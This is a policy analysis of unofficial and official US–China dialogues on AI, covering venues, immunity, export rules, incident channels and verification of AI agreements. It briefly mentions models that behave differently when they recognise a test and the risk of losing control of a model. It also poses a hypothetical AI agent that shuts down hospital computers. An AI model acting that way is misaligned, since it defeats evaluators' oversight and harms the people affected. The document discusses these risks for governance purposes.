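The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest funded the dialogue. The teams met in neutral countries, or by video during the pandemic. They met in Munich in February 2024 and again in February 2025, the second time alongside the Munich Security Conference. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, led the American team in 2025. The Chinese side could draw on nearly 30 experts.

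The participants published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series at Brookings, said this eased the pressure on them, as did dinners and conversations outside the sessions. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole considered the memos among the most valuable exchanges, because a country that thinks its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to neglect safety too.

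The two sides also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system causes an accident, without revealing whether the system was American or Chinese. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese could play on the same team. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, which showed each what the other feared most.

Their best-known product is a pair of glossaries, one American and one Chinese, whose definitions can be compared. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) came out that August and has since gained ten more terms. At the Munich round in 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risks and each defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The work is slow, but Xiao pointed out that the five official nuclear powers had needed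 ten years of difficult discussions to agree on a nuclear glossary.

Members of both delegations also contributed to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson et al.). Neither government seems to have adopted the glossaries. They could still help the officials setting up the incident channel, since the two governments have not given it the same name.

### Scientists, companies and other convenors

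The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists, who publicly try to influence governments. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started the series with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. They first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British AI summit, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Later meetings were in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

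Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) sign and publish statements. In London in 2026, they warned that people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, hosted that meeting with an Oxford research group. Tsinghua's account does not list the meeting's funders.

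Governments don't have to act on a scientists' statement, but some signatories have influence at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how Yao, Fu and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council, helped build CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Their contacts abroad contributed to its creation, as did China's own priorities.

AI company staff met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere took part, along with Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024). The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. The Shaikh Group, which usually mediates in conflicts, convened the talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety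 'Secret Meeting'*. The same article reported that the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that governments knew about the talks. The participants discussed AI risks and investment in safety research, but they do not appear to have published a joint statement.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a mediator based in Geneva, spent two years consulting Chinese, American and other experts on a draft code of conduct for military AI. The participants included former officials with backgrounds in the military, intelligence and weapons design. HD wanted to get away from countries' public positions at the United Nations and find limits before AI weapons became too common to restrict.

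HD and Tsinghua's centre also held four rounds of talks between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, described in Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). One scenario involved a military AI system that misidentifies a civilian ship. The experts wanted standard ways for agencies and countries to communicate after such an incident, and the new American–Chinese channel will need these too.

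A meeting in Thailand in May 2024 dealt with similar questions. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) does not name the convenor, though the group's earlier work on a code of conduct resembles HD's. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm causes an invented country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident. The American side brought draft standards for testing military AI, including how to investigate such an incident.

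| Series | Convenors | Funders, where named | Places | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security, since 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua CISS | Minderoo Foundation, Berggruen Institute | Neutral countries, and by video | Parallel glossaries, a paper by members of both teams |
| IDAIS, since 2023 | Safe AI Forum, with local hosts | – | Near Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai, London | Signed statements |
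| Company meetings, 2023 | Shaikh Group | – | Geneva | – |
| Code of conduct for military AI | HD | – | In person and online | Draft code |
| China–Europe talks, 2024–25 | HD and Tsinghua CISS | – | – | Summary of findings |

Several broader dialogues now also cover AI. In October 2025 the China-U.S. Green Fund and an American partner, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, held off-the-record talks in Beijing on the digital economy, but published a list of shared conclusions in the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). In August 2026 Chinese officials and think tanks met Americans from the Asia Society and other groups in Beijing for semi-official talks, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, joined several more dialogues in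 Shanghai and Beijing that summer, she said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) counted a dozen unofficial or semi-official discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. That count is probably too low if it refers to individual meetings, because IDAIS had met five times, the Chinese and European experts four times, and the companies twice, while Brookings and Tsinghua had held at least six rounds since the start of 2024. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met in neutral countries, but several of the broader dialogues in 2025 and 2026 took place in China, which American experts can visit without appearing to concede anything.

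### Did unofficial talks prepare the nuclear statement?

China first said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in Lima, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Participants in unofficial talks have claimed some of the credit. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who attended several, told NPR that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue". Kahl said, more cautiously, that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on the principle and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest, who helped pay for the series, said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

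Forrest's version is the least convincing. Brookings published the glossary only eleven weeks before the Lima meeting, and its first six terms, including "autonomy and automation" and "lethality", did not deal specifically with nuclear command.

There is better evidence for Kahl's. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams believed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese experts had therefore accepted the principle at least seven months before their president endorsed it. The American participants who went to Thailand also met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to report back on what they heard.

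The US government did not need persuading to limit AI in nuclear command. The Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said in November 2023 that the White House wanted to discuss such limits with China. If unofficial talks made the difference, they must have done so by persuading the Chinese government.

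No Chinese document made public so far seems to show that unofficial talks contributed to the official Geneva talks or the Lima statement. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre described both without crediting unofficial talks for either. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) mentions the official AI dialogue and the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions just before the sentence on nuclear weapons. But governments seldom thank think tanks, so their silence is weak evidence that the unofficial talks had no effect.

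Jake Sullivan's meetings with Chinese leaders, including his visit to Beijing less than three months before Lima, are another possible explanation for the Lima statement. Other official contacts are less likely explanations. The Geneva round is not believed to have dealt with nuclear decisions, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, and Dawn reported that official talks on nuclear arms had resumed briefly and then stalled. The statement was also easy to agree to. One expert told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on the principle, and Biden was looking for results from his last meeting with Xi.

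Unofficial talks probably made the statement easier to reach by showing Washington that the question was worth raising. Shanahan's claim that they made it possible goes beyond the evidence.

An example from outside AI is more persuasive. China cut off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council at the time, told NPR that her side used unofficial talks to suggest how the military contacts might resume, and at what level. Officials supplied the ideas, used the experts to test them, and then negotiated the details through formal channels. The two presidents agreed in November 2023 to restart the contacts. Beran now has a reason to praise unofficial talks, since the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations chose her as its next president,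 but she was describing what her own government did.

Participants have also claimed that unofficial talks put AI on the agenda of the presidents' 2023 summit. One told DefenseScoop that officials had to get comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. That is plausible, but ChatGPT had made AI hard for any government to ignore that year, and both countries had just attended the British AI summit.

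It is also unclear whether experts influenced the decision to create the incident channel. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao called for the two countries to communicate better about major AI incidents. They agreed to set up a channel in September, but alarm over the Mythos model could explain that decision on its own.

### Objections and replies

Some of the Chinese participants are close to their government. By its own account, Tsinghua's centre does research for China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and finance. Participants in the Thailand talks regarded links to government as an advantage, because experts without them could not influence policy. One former American official briefed old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped the Chinese did the same. Close ties to the government could, however, keep Chinese participants from saying anything it has not approved.

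Chinese experts with ministry contracts keep their access to their government whichever party governs in Washington, while Americans who served one president may lose theirs under the next. Kahl, who worked for Biden, probably has much less influence with the Trump administration. American convenors would benefit from including people both parties trust.

The talks could also leak sensitive information. Guest and Williams warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants may spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or accidentally reveal how capable their country's systems are. The former official in the Thailand talks assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence. The official did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get it there faster.

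That answers the worry about being watched but does not help if someone reveals too much. Scenarios with invented countries reduce this risk because nobody has to describe a real weapon. Staff from AI companies are harder to protect because a rival would want to know what they know about their own models.

The flow of information can also be a reason to talk. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official, said in July 2026 that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI and where it is vulnerable (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She was defending official talks, but her argument applies to unofficial ones too. It will not reassure the Chinese, since she also spoke of learning how to exploit those vulnerabilities.

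In a Brookings podcast that July, two former American officials who take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua series responded to sceptics who ask what the dialogues have achieved. R. David Edelman said that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, so they rely on outsiders for ideas, which they can disown if they wish. Ryan Hass said that progress had been uneven, with meetings that seemed to go nowhere followed by sudden advances.

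Hass also unintentionally supplied some evidence for the sceptics. He called the Biden administration's one official round on AI "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Brookings and Tsinghua had by then held nine rounds and said publicly that unofficial and official talks could inform one another. If the experts' work had been reaching the officials who planned the Geneva round, it should have prevented at least that mistake.

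Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS who takes part in a dialogue on economics, told NPR that unofficial talks can gain time and lay groundwork but cannot replace leadership by governments. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese experts and agencies a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Both men work at institutions that convene unofficial talks, so they have little reason to understate what such talks can do.

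Funders have interests too. Forrest's fortune comes from iron ore, most of which his company sells to China, so he would lose a great deal in a war or a trade blockade. Kahl answered in general terms that Brookings was committed to independence. There is no sign that Forrest influenced the definitions or scenarios, and both governments share his interest in avoiding a war. Eaton's experience suggests that a funder's reputation can hurt a dialogue even when the funder does not interfere.

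A more ordinary problem is that funders and convenors need success stories. The Berggruen Institute helps pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua series, and its magazine, Noema, promoted the talks in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. Brookings counts agreement on human control of nuclear decisions among the results of the series. Accounts from officials such as Beran, who describe how they used unofficial talks, deserve more weight than accounts from the people who organise or pay for the talks.

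Convenors may also be inviting the wrong people. An article in China-US Focus criticizes the dialogues for including mostly foreign policy and military experts and few people from industry or technical fields. IDAIS is a partial exception because its members are leading scientists. But the 2023 Geneva meetings included staff from American companies and no one from the big Chinese technology companies, so the two sides could not compare how their developers actually test models.

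### Work for experts between official rounds

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who convenes unofficial talks, argued in May that there would never be a good time for diplomacy on AI but that 2026 was much better than 2024 (Singer (2026)). Now that the two governments have agreed to an official dialogue, the experts in unofficial talks no longer have to keep the only channel open and can work on questions too technical for a meeting led by finance and trade officials.

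At a Brookings discussion in October, Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, suggested discussing how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Neither topic requires a country to accept limits on its own systems. Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss incidents that are already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubted that AI was ready for arms control because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred working on standards and guidelines, which experts can draft without committing anyone.

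The governments could give such a group a written question and a deadline. HD and Tsinghua recommended inviting defence and foreign policy officials to observe their China–Europe talks. Doing the same here would help because the observers would go into the next official round knowing what the experts had agreed, though their presence would make the discussion less frank.

An American and a Chinese institution can convene these dialogues without outside help, as Brookings and Tsinghua have for seven years. A third-party convenor such as the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) becomes more useful if one government stops its experts from working with the other country's institutions. HD also brings in experts from other regions, which Beijing would probably welcome more than Washington would.

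The choice of place could make a practical difference. In May 2024 the American and Chinese governments held their AI talks in Geneva while specialists, some of whom had spent years on the same problems, were meeting unofficially in Thailand. If the specialists had met in Geneva a day or two before the official talks, they could have briefed both delegations.

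## What the host and the delegations must arrange

After two governments agree on a place for talks, their officials must still decide who will attend, how those people will be protected from the host's courts, what they may tell each other, and what each side will announce. Mistakes in these arrangements can spoil talks that both governments want.

### Mandate and matched delegations

The first step is a written mandate in which each government tells the other which questions it wants to discuss and what its delegates may agree to without consulting their capital. Two weeks before the New York round, officials were preparing for the first talks of Donald Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI, as Chen reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026). The two sides instead held one AI session in a round of trade talks, which calls for different delegates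 than talks devoted to AI.

The two sides' agendas for November also did not obviously match. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary listed neither topic.

For each question, both delegations need someone who does the same job. For incident alerts, each needs the official who would receive an overnight warning and an engineer who can read a model's logs. The delegation leaders should hold similar rank, since a dispute over rank ended the ambassadors' talks in Geneva in 1957. Officials can spot a mismatch like the one in Geneva in 2024 by exchanging names and job titles a couple of weeks ahead. Otherwise they will discover it during the talks, when one side asks technical questions and the other reads out statements and promises to reply later.

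### Entry and legal protection

An engineer who flies in for three days lacks the immunity that an ambassador posted in the host country has. The usual solution is to treat the delegation as a "special mission", a temporary mission that one state sends to another with its consent. A 1969 UN convention covers such missions, but neither the United States nor China has joined it, so much depends on the host's own law.

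Switzerland has a clear legal framework for protecting delegations. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) allows the government to grant privileges and immunities to special missions and international conferences. These can include immunity from legal proceedings, protection for documents and diplomatic bags, free communication, and exemption from Swiss entry requirements. In Geneva, special missions count as permanent missions, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Practical Manual of the regime of privileges and immunities and other facilities*. The government decides case by case how much protection to give. It can also let the foreign ministry grant temporary protection, which saves time when talks are arranged within a few weeks.

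A conference qualifies only if most of its participants represent states or international bodies and it has a suitable sponsor, such as an international organisation, Switzerland itself or a group of states. International non-governmental organisations can receive money and other support under the Act but not immunities, so experts at an unofficial dialogue usually arrive as ordinary visitors.

Staff from AI companies have particular reason to care about immunity. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, while she was changing planes in Vancouver, because the United States wanted to try her for fraud. She had no diplomatic status. A Chinese AI executive invited to a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States will remember her case. The host should therefore confirm in writing the name of each person who has immunity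 and the date it begins. If lawyers are still arguing over that list in the last week before the talks, some specialists will probably stay at home.

Some participants may be unable to attend even if the United States or China hosts the talks. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa to address the United Nations in New York, and the General Assembly moved the debate to Geneva. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. For some of them, a session in Beijing or Shanghai may be the only one they can attend.

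Officials should also check every name against the sanctions lists of both governments and the host. The United States sanctioned General Li Shangfu in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. After Li became China's defence minister in 2023, American officials said the sanctions did not prevent a meeting, but China refused one in Singapore that June while the sanctions remained in force.

### What the specialists may tell each other

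American export rules cover conversations as well as goods. Under *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a person "releases" technology by discussing it with a foreigner or letting a foreigner inspect something that reveals it. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats such a release inside the United States as an export. Site visits, oral briefings and demonstrations can all count, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The rule on releases covers exchanges "in the United States or abroad", so it still applies if a delegation moves the conversation to Geneva.

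US export rules don't cover published information, and officials can discuss which incidents deserve a warning without explaining how to build a model. It is riskier for an engineer to explain why a safety test failed, because the explanation may reveal how the model works. The risk is greater if the listener works for an organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List, because the speaker may then need a licence to share almost anything unpublished. The department added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu to that list in January 2025.

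A company that takes a closed model's weights to a joint test may be relying on the US government's promise not to enforce an export rule. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days, barring companies from exporting the weights of the most powerful models to China (Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). The rule exempts openly published weights and closed models weaker than the best open ones (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*). The Trump administration said in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, Congress's audit office found that the rule was still legally in effect because the Commerce Department had not completed the steps to rescind it (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)).

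Chinese delegates face restrictions that are harder for outsiders to judge. Under the state secrets law, which China revised in 2024, people with access to secrets need approval to travel abroad. Agencies must also protect "work secrets", a loosely defined class of material below state secrets. Since 2023 the counter-espionage law has covered documents and data that bear on national security, even if nobody has classified them. As a result, a Chinese engineer may not know whether these rules cover a log file.

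Both governments can reduce these risks by approving a written list of topics and documents before anyone travels. Specialists without that approval tend to fall silent or stick to published papers, and the other side may mistake their caution for bad faith.

### The room and the vocabulary

Each delegation needs a room that it controls, with a secure line home. Diplomatic missions already have such rooms, which is a good reason to alternate the talks between the two missions, as American and Soviet negotiators did in Geneva.

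Phones and laptops normally stay outside the meeting room, which makes it hard to demonstrate an AI model, since models usually run on a connected computer. The host could buy a machine that neither side has handled, keep it off every network and load an openly published model. Both delegations should have a chance to examine the machine before the day of the meeting, because if security officers refuse to allow it in that morning, the presenters will have to use slides instead.

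If interpreters speak after each delegate instead of at the same time, an eight-hour meeting like the one in New York contains about four hours of discussion. Each side should bring its own interpreters so that it can check the other side's interpretation. The interpreters need the technical vocabulary in advance.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a remark about preventing accidents can be mistranslated as one about stopping attackers. In Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi Jinping wanted to guard against the "security risks" of AI. Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. Those words do not show whether the presidents had the same problem in mind. Delegates could begin with a dozen terms from the glossaries that American and Chinese experts have already written.

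### Who pays

The host usually pays for the venue and the police. Singapore spent S$16.3 million (about US$12 million), mostly on security, for the summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un in June 2018. The prime minister had expected to spend about S$20 million. Singapore also paid for the North Korean delegation's hotel.

That bill covered two leaders and about 2,500 journalists. A meeting of thirty officials at a diplomatic mission would cost a small fraction of it, so many more countries could afford to host one. Under the Swiss Act, the federal government can contribute money to conferences, provide premises and staff, and order extra police protection. It can also compensate the canton (the regional government) for some of the added security work.

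A host's funding causes problems when the host expects publicity in return. A government that has spent millions will want its leader in the photographs, which is awkward if the delegations wanted a quiet meeting. The delegations should agree with the host on its public role before they accept its money. If the host plans a press centre that neither delegation requested, that is an early sign that its role has not been settled.

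### Announcements and follow-up

After the Geneva talks of May 2024, the two governments issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", while the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs. In their accounts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. These differences did little harm, because neither government claimed that the other had promised anything.

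Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced nor the "minimum guardrails" in press reports. Its only mention of AI is Xi's general call for the two countries to coordinate and to keep AI under human control. Chinese readouts are often brief, so Beijing may well accept both points. But if an AI weapon misfires, American officials could end up citing a commitment that China never published.

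Delegates can prevent this by drafting, before they leave, a few sentences in both languages for both governments to publish. Each side can then add its own commentary. If the delegations cannot agree on even three sentences, they probably have not agreed on the substance either, and drafting the text together lets them discover this before the press conference.

For follow-up, the delegations need a list of tasks, a named contact on each side and a date for the next meeting. The exchange promised for November 2026 still had no announced date by the middle of that month. Setting a date makes it harder for a promised meeting to lapse unnoticed, because somebody has to explain why it didn't take place. It doesn't guarantee that the meeting will happen, however. Russia called off the 2022 Cairo meeting one day before it was due to start.

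### Commissions, message centres and naval talks

Follow-up is easier when a permanent body does it. The 1972 treaty on missile defences provided for a Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about compliance. Each side appointed a commissioner, a deputy and a staff of advisers. They met privately in Geneva at least twice a year and could write to each other between sessions. Neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

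In 1975 the Americans used the commission to ask about a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking missiles during tests, a use the treaty restricted. The activity soon stopped, and because the discussions were private, the Soviets did not have to admit anything.

The commission did worse with a larger dispute. In 1983 the Americans discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviets insisted that it was for tracking objects in space and did not concede the violation until 1989. Critics in the Reagan administration thought the private sessions had helped Moscow bury the issue. Their concern about secrecy was reasonable, but a public forum or a different city would probably not have made the Soviets give up the radar any sooner.

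Warnings that must arrive within minutes need a different arrangement. American and Soviet officials negotiated in Geneva over nuclear risk reduction centres, but the agreement they signed in September 1987 put one centre in each capital. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Soviets put theirs in the defence ministry. Staff are on duty day and night and exchange notices of missile launches and other information over dedicated links. They send many of these notices in fixed formats, which leave little to translate.

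Some early proposals put American and Soviet officers in a single centre. With separate centres, neither side had to let the other's officers near its communications, and staff could reach their own leaders directly, without the extra step that an office in a neutral city would have added.

Washington and Moscow later agreed, in June 2000, to open a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would exchange data on missile launches. It never opened, partly because the governments could not settle who would pay taxes and who would be liable for damage. Anyone who proposes a jointly staffed centre for AI should address such legal questions first.

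The American and Chinese armed forces have standing talks on safety at sea and in the air, under an agreement of January 1998. They normally take turns hosting. Between April 2024 and November 2025 they met in Honolulu, Qingdao, Shanghai and then Hawaii again. The American command for the region is in Hawaii and Qingdao is a major naval base, so the host can easily bring in officers who deal with encounters between the two sides' ships and aircraft.

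Taking turns has not kept disputes from disrupting these talks. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In December 2020 the Chinese officers did not join a video session after a dispute about the agenda. The venue can hardly have been the obstacle there, since nobody had to travel.

### Where to put the incident channel

The experience of these bodies suggests splitting the AI incident channel in two. Alerts should pass directly between an office in Washington and one in Beijing, both staffed at all hours. A small commission should handle the slower work of deciding which incidents warrant an alert and reviewing past alerts. It could meet twice a year, alternately in the United States and China, with Geneva or another city as an agreed substitute if visits become impossible.

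In Washington, the State Department's centre already handles urgent messages of this kind, though its staff know more about missiles than about AI models. The choice in Beijing is less obvious, because the foreign ministry knows how to talk to Washington but the internet regulator and the industry ministry know the companies. Whichever office is chosen, its duty officer must be able to reach, at any hour, someone with authority to reply and someone who understands the fault.

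The commission's first job would be to write the alert criteria that the two governments still lack. Without them, a duty officer is likely to send nothing, since an unnecessary alert embarrasses the government and a failure to send a needed one may never be discovered. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche sees a similar gap in what each side would do after receiving a warning.

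The two offices should also exchange a test message every week or so. If a test goes unanswered for a day, a real warning might too.

### Joint testing and neutral inspectors

A venue for joint testing is harder to find than one for an alert desk, because the models and the computers that run them are valuable. The easiest version is an exchange of testing practices, which needs only a meeting room. Bessent expected such an exchange, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For a more practical exercise, each side could download the same openly published model, run the same tests at home and compare results. They would not need a neutral laboratory, but they would have to leave out test questions that could help someone build a weapon.

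A neutral laboratory for closed models would put most of the risk on American companies, because many leading Chinese models are already open. A company would have to send its model weights abroad and trust the laboratory's staff to keep them from being copied. The laboratory's technicians would be foreigners under American export rules, so any licence would have to cover them as well as the Chinese visitors.

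Research on verification deals mostly with the more ambitious task of checking that countries keep to limits on building or using AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them. Countries must therefore let outsiders in now, before the tools that would make visits less intrusive are ready.

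Inspectors would use some methods familiar from nuclear safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes cameras in data centres to help ensure that nobody tampers with chips or diverts them, and visits during construction to rule out hidden rooms. Satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and news reports could help locate undeclared sites. These methods are good at finding buildings and chips but reveal much less about what the chips are computing, which inspectors would need to know to check compliance with a rule on testing or training.

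A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require each country to gather its AI chips in data centres open to international verification. According to the draft's commentary, this should be straightforward for large sites, since intelligence agencies probably know where they are, while national authorities would do more of the work on small ones. The commentary also cites the START treaty of 1991, under which inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Those inspectors were checking limits that Washington and Moscow had already agreed on, whereas Washington and Beijing have not agreed on comparable limits for AI.

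*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a more gradual approach, with trial inspections of only the largest computing clusters and careful protection for trade secrets. It notes that Soviet objections to inspectors delayed Cold War agreements, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies could make the same argument, with more money at stake.

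Other researchers have suggested a small computing facility, trusted by both sides, where inspectors would rerun samples of a declared training run to check whether the results match. Such a facility is the strongest reason to build on neutral ground. But both sides would have to trust its chips, and the country under inspection would have to hand over some of its data and weights. Small numerical differences between machines can also make an accurate declaration look false, and the facility could not check undeclared work.

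Inspectors can come from a third country, but for most inspections they would have to travel to data centres in places such as Virginia or Inner Mongolia, wherever their organisation had its headquarters. Similarly, while the American and Soviet governments negotiated in Geneva in 1988 over how to measure underground nuclear tests, their scientists had to work at the test sites. That August, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Two years later the governments signed verification rules that allowed such measurements.

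A first joint test of closed AI models could follow that pattern. Chinese specialists would watch an American team test a model in the United States, on a screen that showed the model's answers but gave no access to its weights. American specialists would watch a Chinese team do the same in China. The companies' lawyers would still have to clear everything the visitors could see.

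## Comparing candidate hosts for a round of AI talks

Organisers can compare possible hosts by ruling out any that fail a basic condition, scoring the rest on a few criteria, and weighting the scores by the purpose of the meeting. The candidates are Switzerland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), South Korea, and alternation between Washington and Beijing. Based on the facts as of early December 2026, alternation ranks first for a meeting of experts, and Switzerland ranks first for an urgent secret contact.

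The expert meeting would last three days, with about a dozen people on each side, and would draft rules for when an AI incident should trigger a warning. Company engineers would probably need to attend. Chen (2026) reports in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* that, before the September talks, American officials had suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

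The urgent contact would follow a serious incident. Suppose an AI agent running in one country has shut down hospital computers in the other. A warning has gone through the incident channel, but the affected government doesn't believe the explanation. Each side wants two trusted officials and an engineer to meet their counterparts secretly and in person within a day or two.

### Conditions a host must meet

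Both governments must accept the host, every delegate must be able to enter and leave safely, and each delegation must have a secure room. A candidate that fails any of these requirements is excluded before scoring, because other strengths, such as a good laboratory, can't make up for a failure such as a refused visa.

Secure rooms are the easiest condition to meet, because the United States and China have embassies in all four third countries and in each other's capitals. Switzerland can also provide a government residence, as it did for the trade talks of May 2025. Those talks used Villa Saladin, which is normally reserved for the Swiss ambassador to the UN, according to The Diplomat (2025).

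Both governments have accepted Switzerland and South Korea as hosts for trade talks, and their defence ministers met in Singapore in May 2024. The UAE qualifies only provisionally, since none of the recent trade rounds or security advisers' meetings took place there.

Safe entry for delegates would require further arrangements. Switzerland, Singapore and South Korea have extradition treaties with the United States, and South Korea and the UAE have them with China, so at least one delegation would want written immunity in each of the four countries. Alternating between the United States and China would also meet the safe-entry requirement only provisionally, because some Chinese AI researchers may not be free to visit the United States.

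The host must also want to hold the talks. The Swiss government has scheduled the Geneva AI summit for the first half of 2027. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (May 2026), Singapore's digital minister called it an honour to host dialogue on AI safety. Neither was an offer to host official American–Chinese talks, so organisers would have to ask all four governments privately.

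### The candidates in December 2026

Switzerland belongs to no military alliance. It has not signed the American-led Pax Silica and was not among the first countries to join WAICO, China's AI organisation. It has had a free trade agreement with China since 2014 and has ordered American F-35 fighters. Its two federal technology institutes helped release an open language model, Apertus, in 2025. They trained it on a national supercomputer that uses Nvidia chips, so Switzerland also depends on American hardware.

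The Swiss have their own reasons to please Washington. Swissinfo's *China–US tariff talks place Swiss diplomacy on centre stage* reports that the Swiss foreign ministry approached both governments in 2025 to bring the trade talks to Geneva, while Switzerland was hoping for relief from American tariffs. But once the delegations arrived, Swiss ministers met them separately about the agenda and logistics, then stayed out of the talks. In February 2026, Geneva hosted negotiations on Ukraine and on Iran in the same week. Dupraz-Dobias (2026) wrote in *Daily Brief* that Swiss good offices had regained their appeal in Washington.

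Singapore has closer ties to both sides. American warships and aircraft use its bases, though it is not a US treaty ally, and China is its largest trading partner. Singapore was one of the seven original signatories of Pax Silica, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). In September its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that WAICO had invited Singapore too and that the government would consider the invitation. The ministry also cited a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China.

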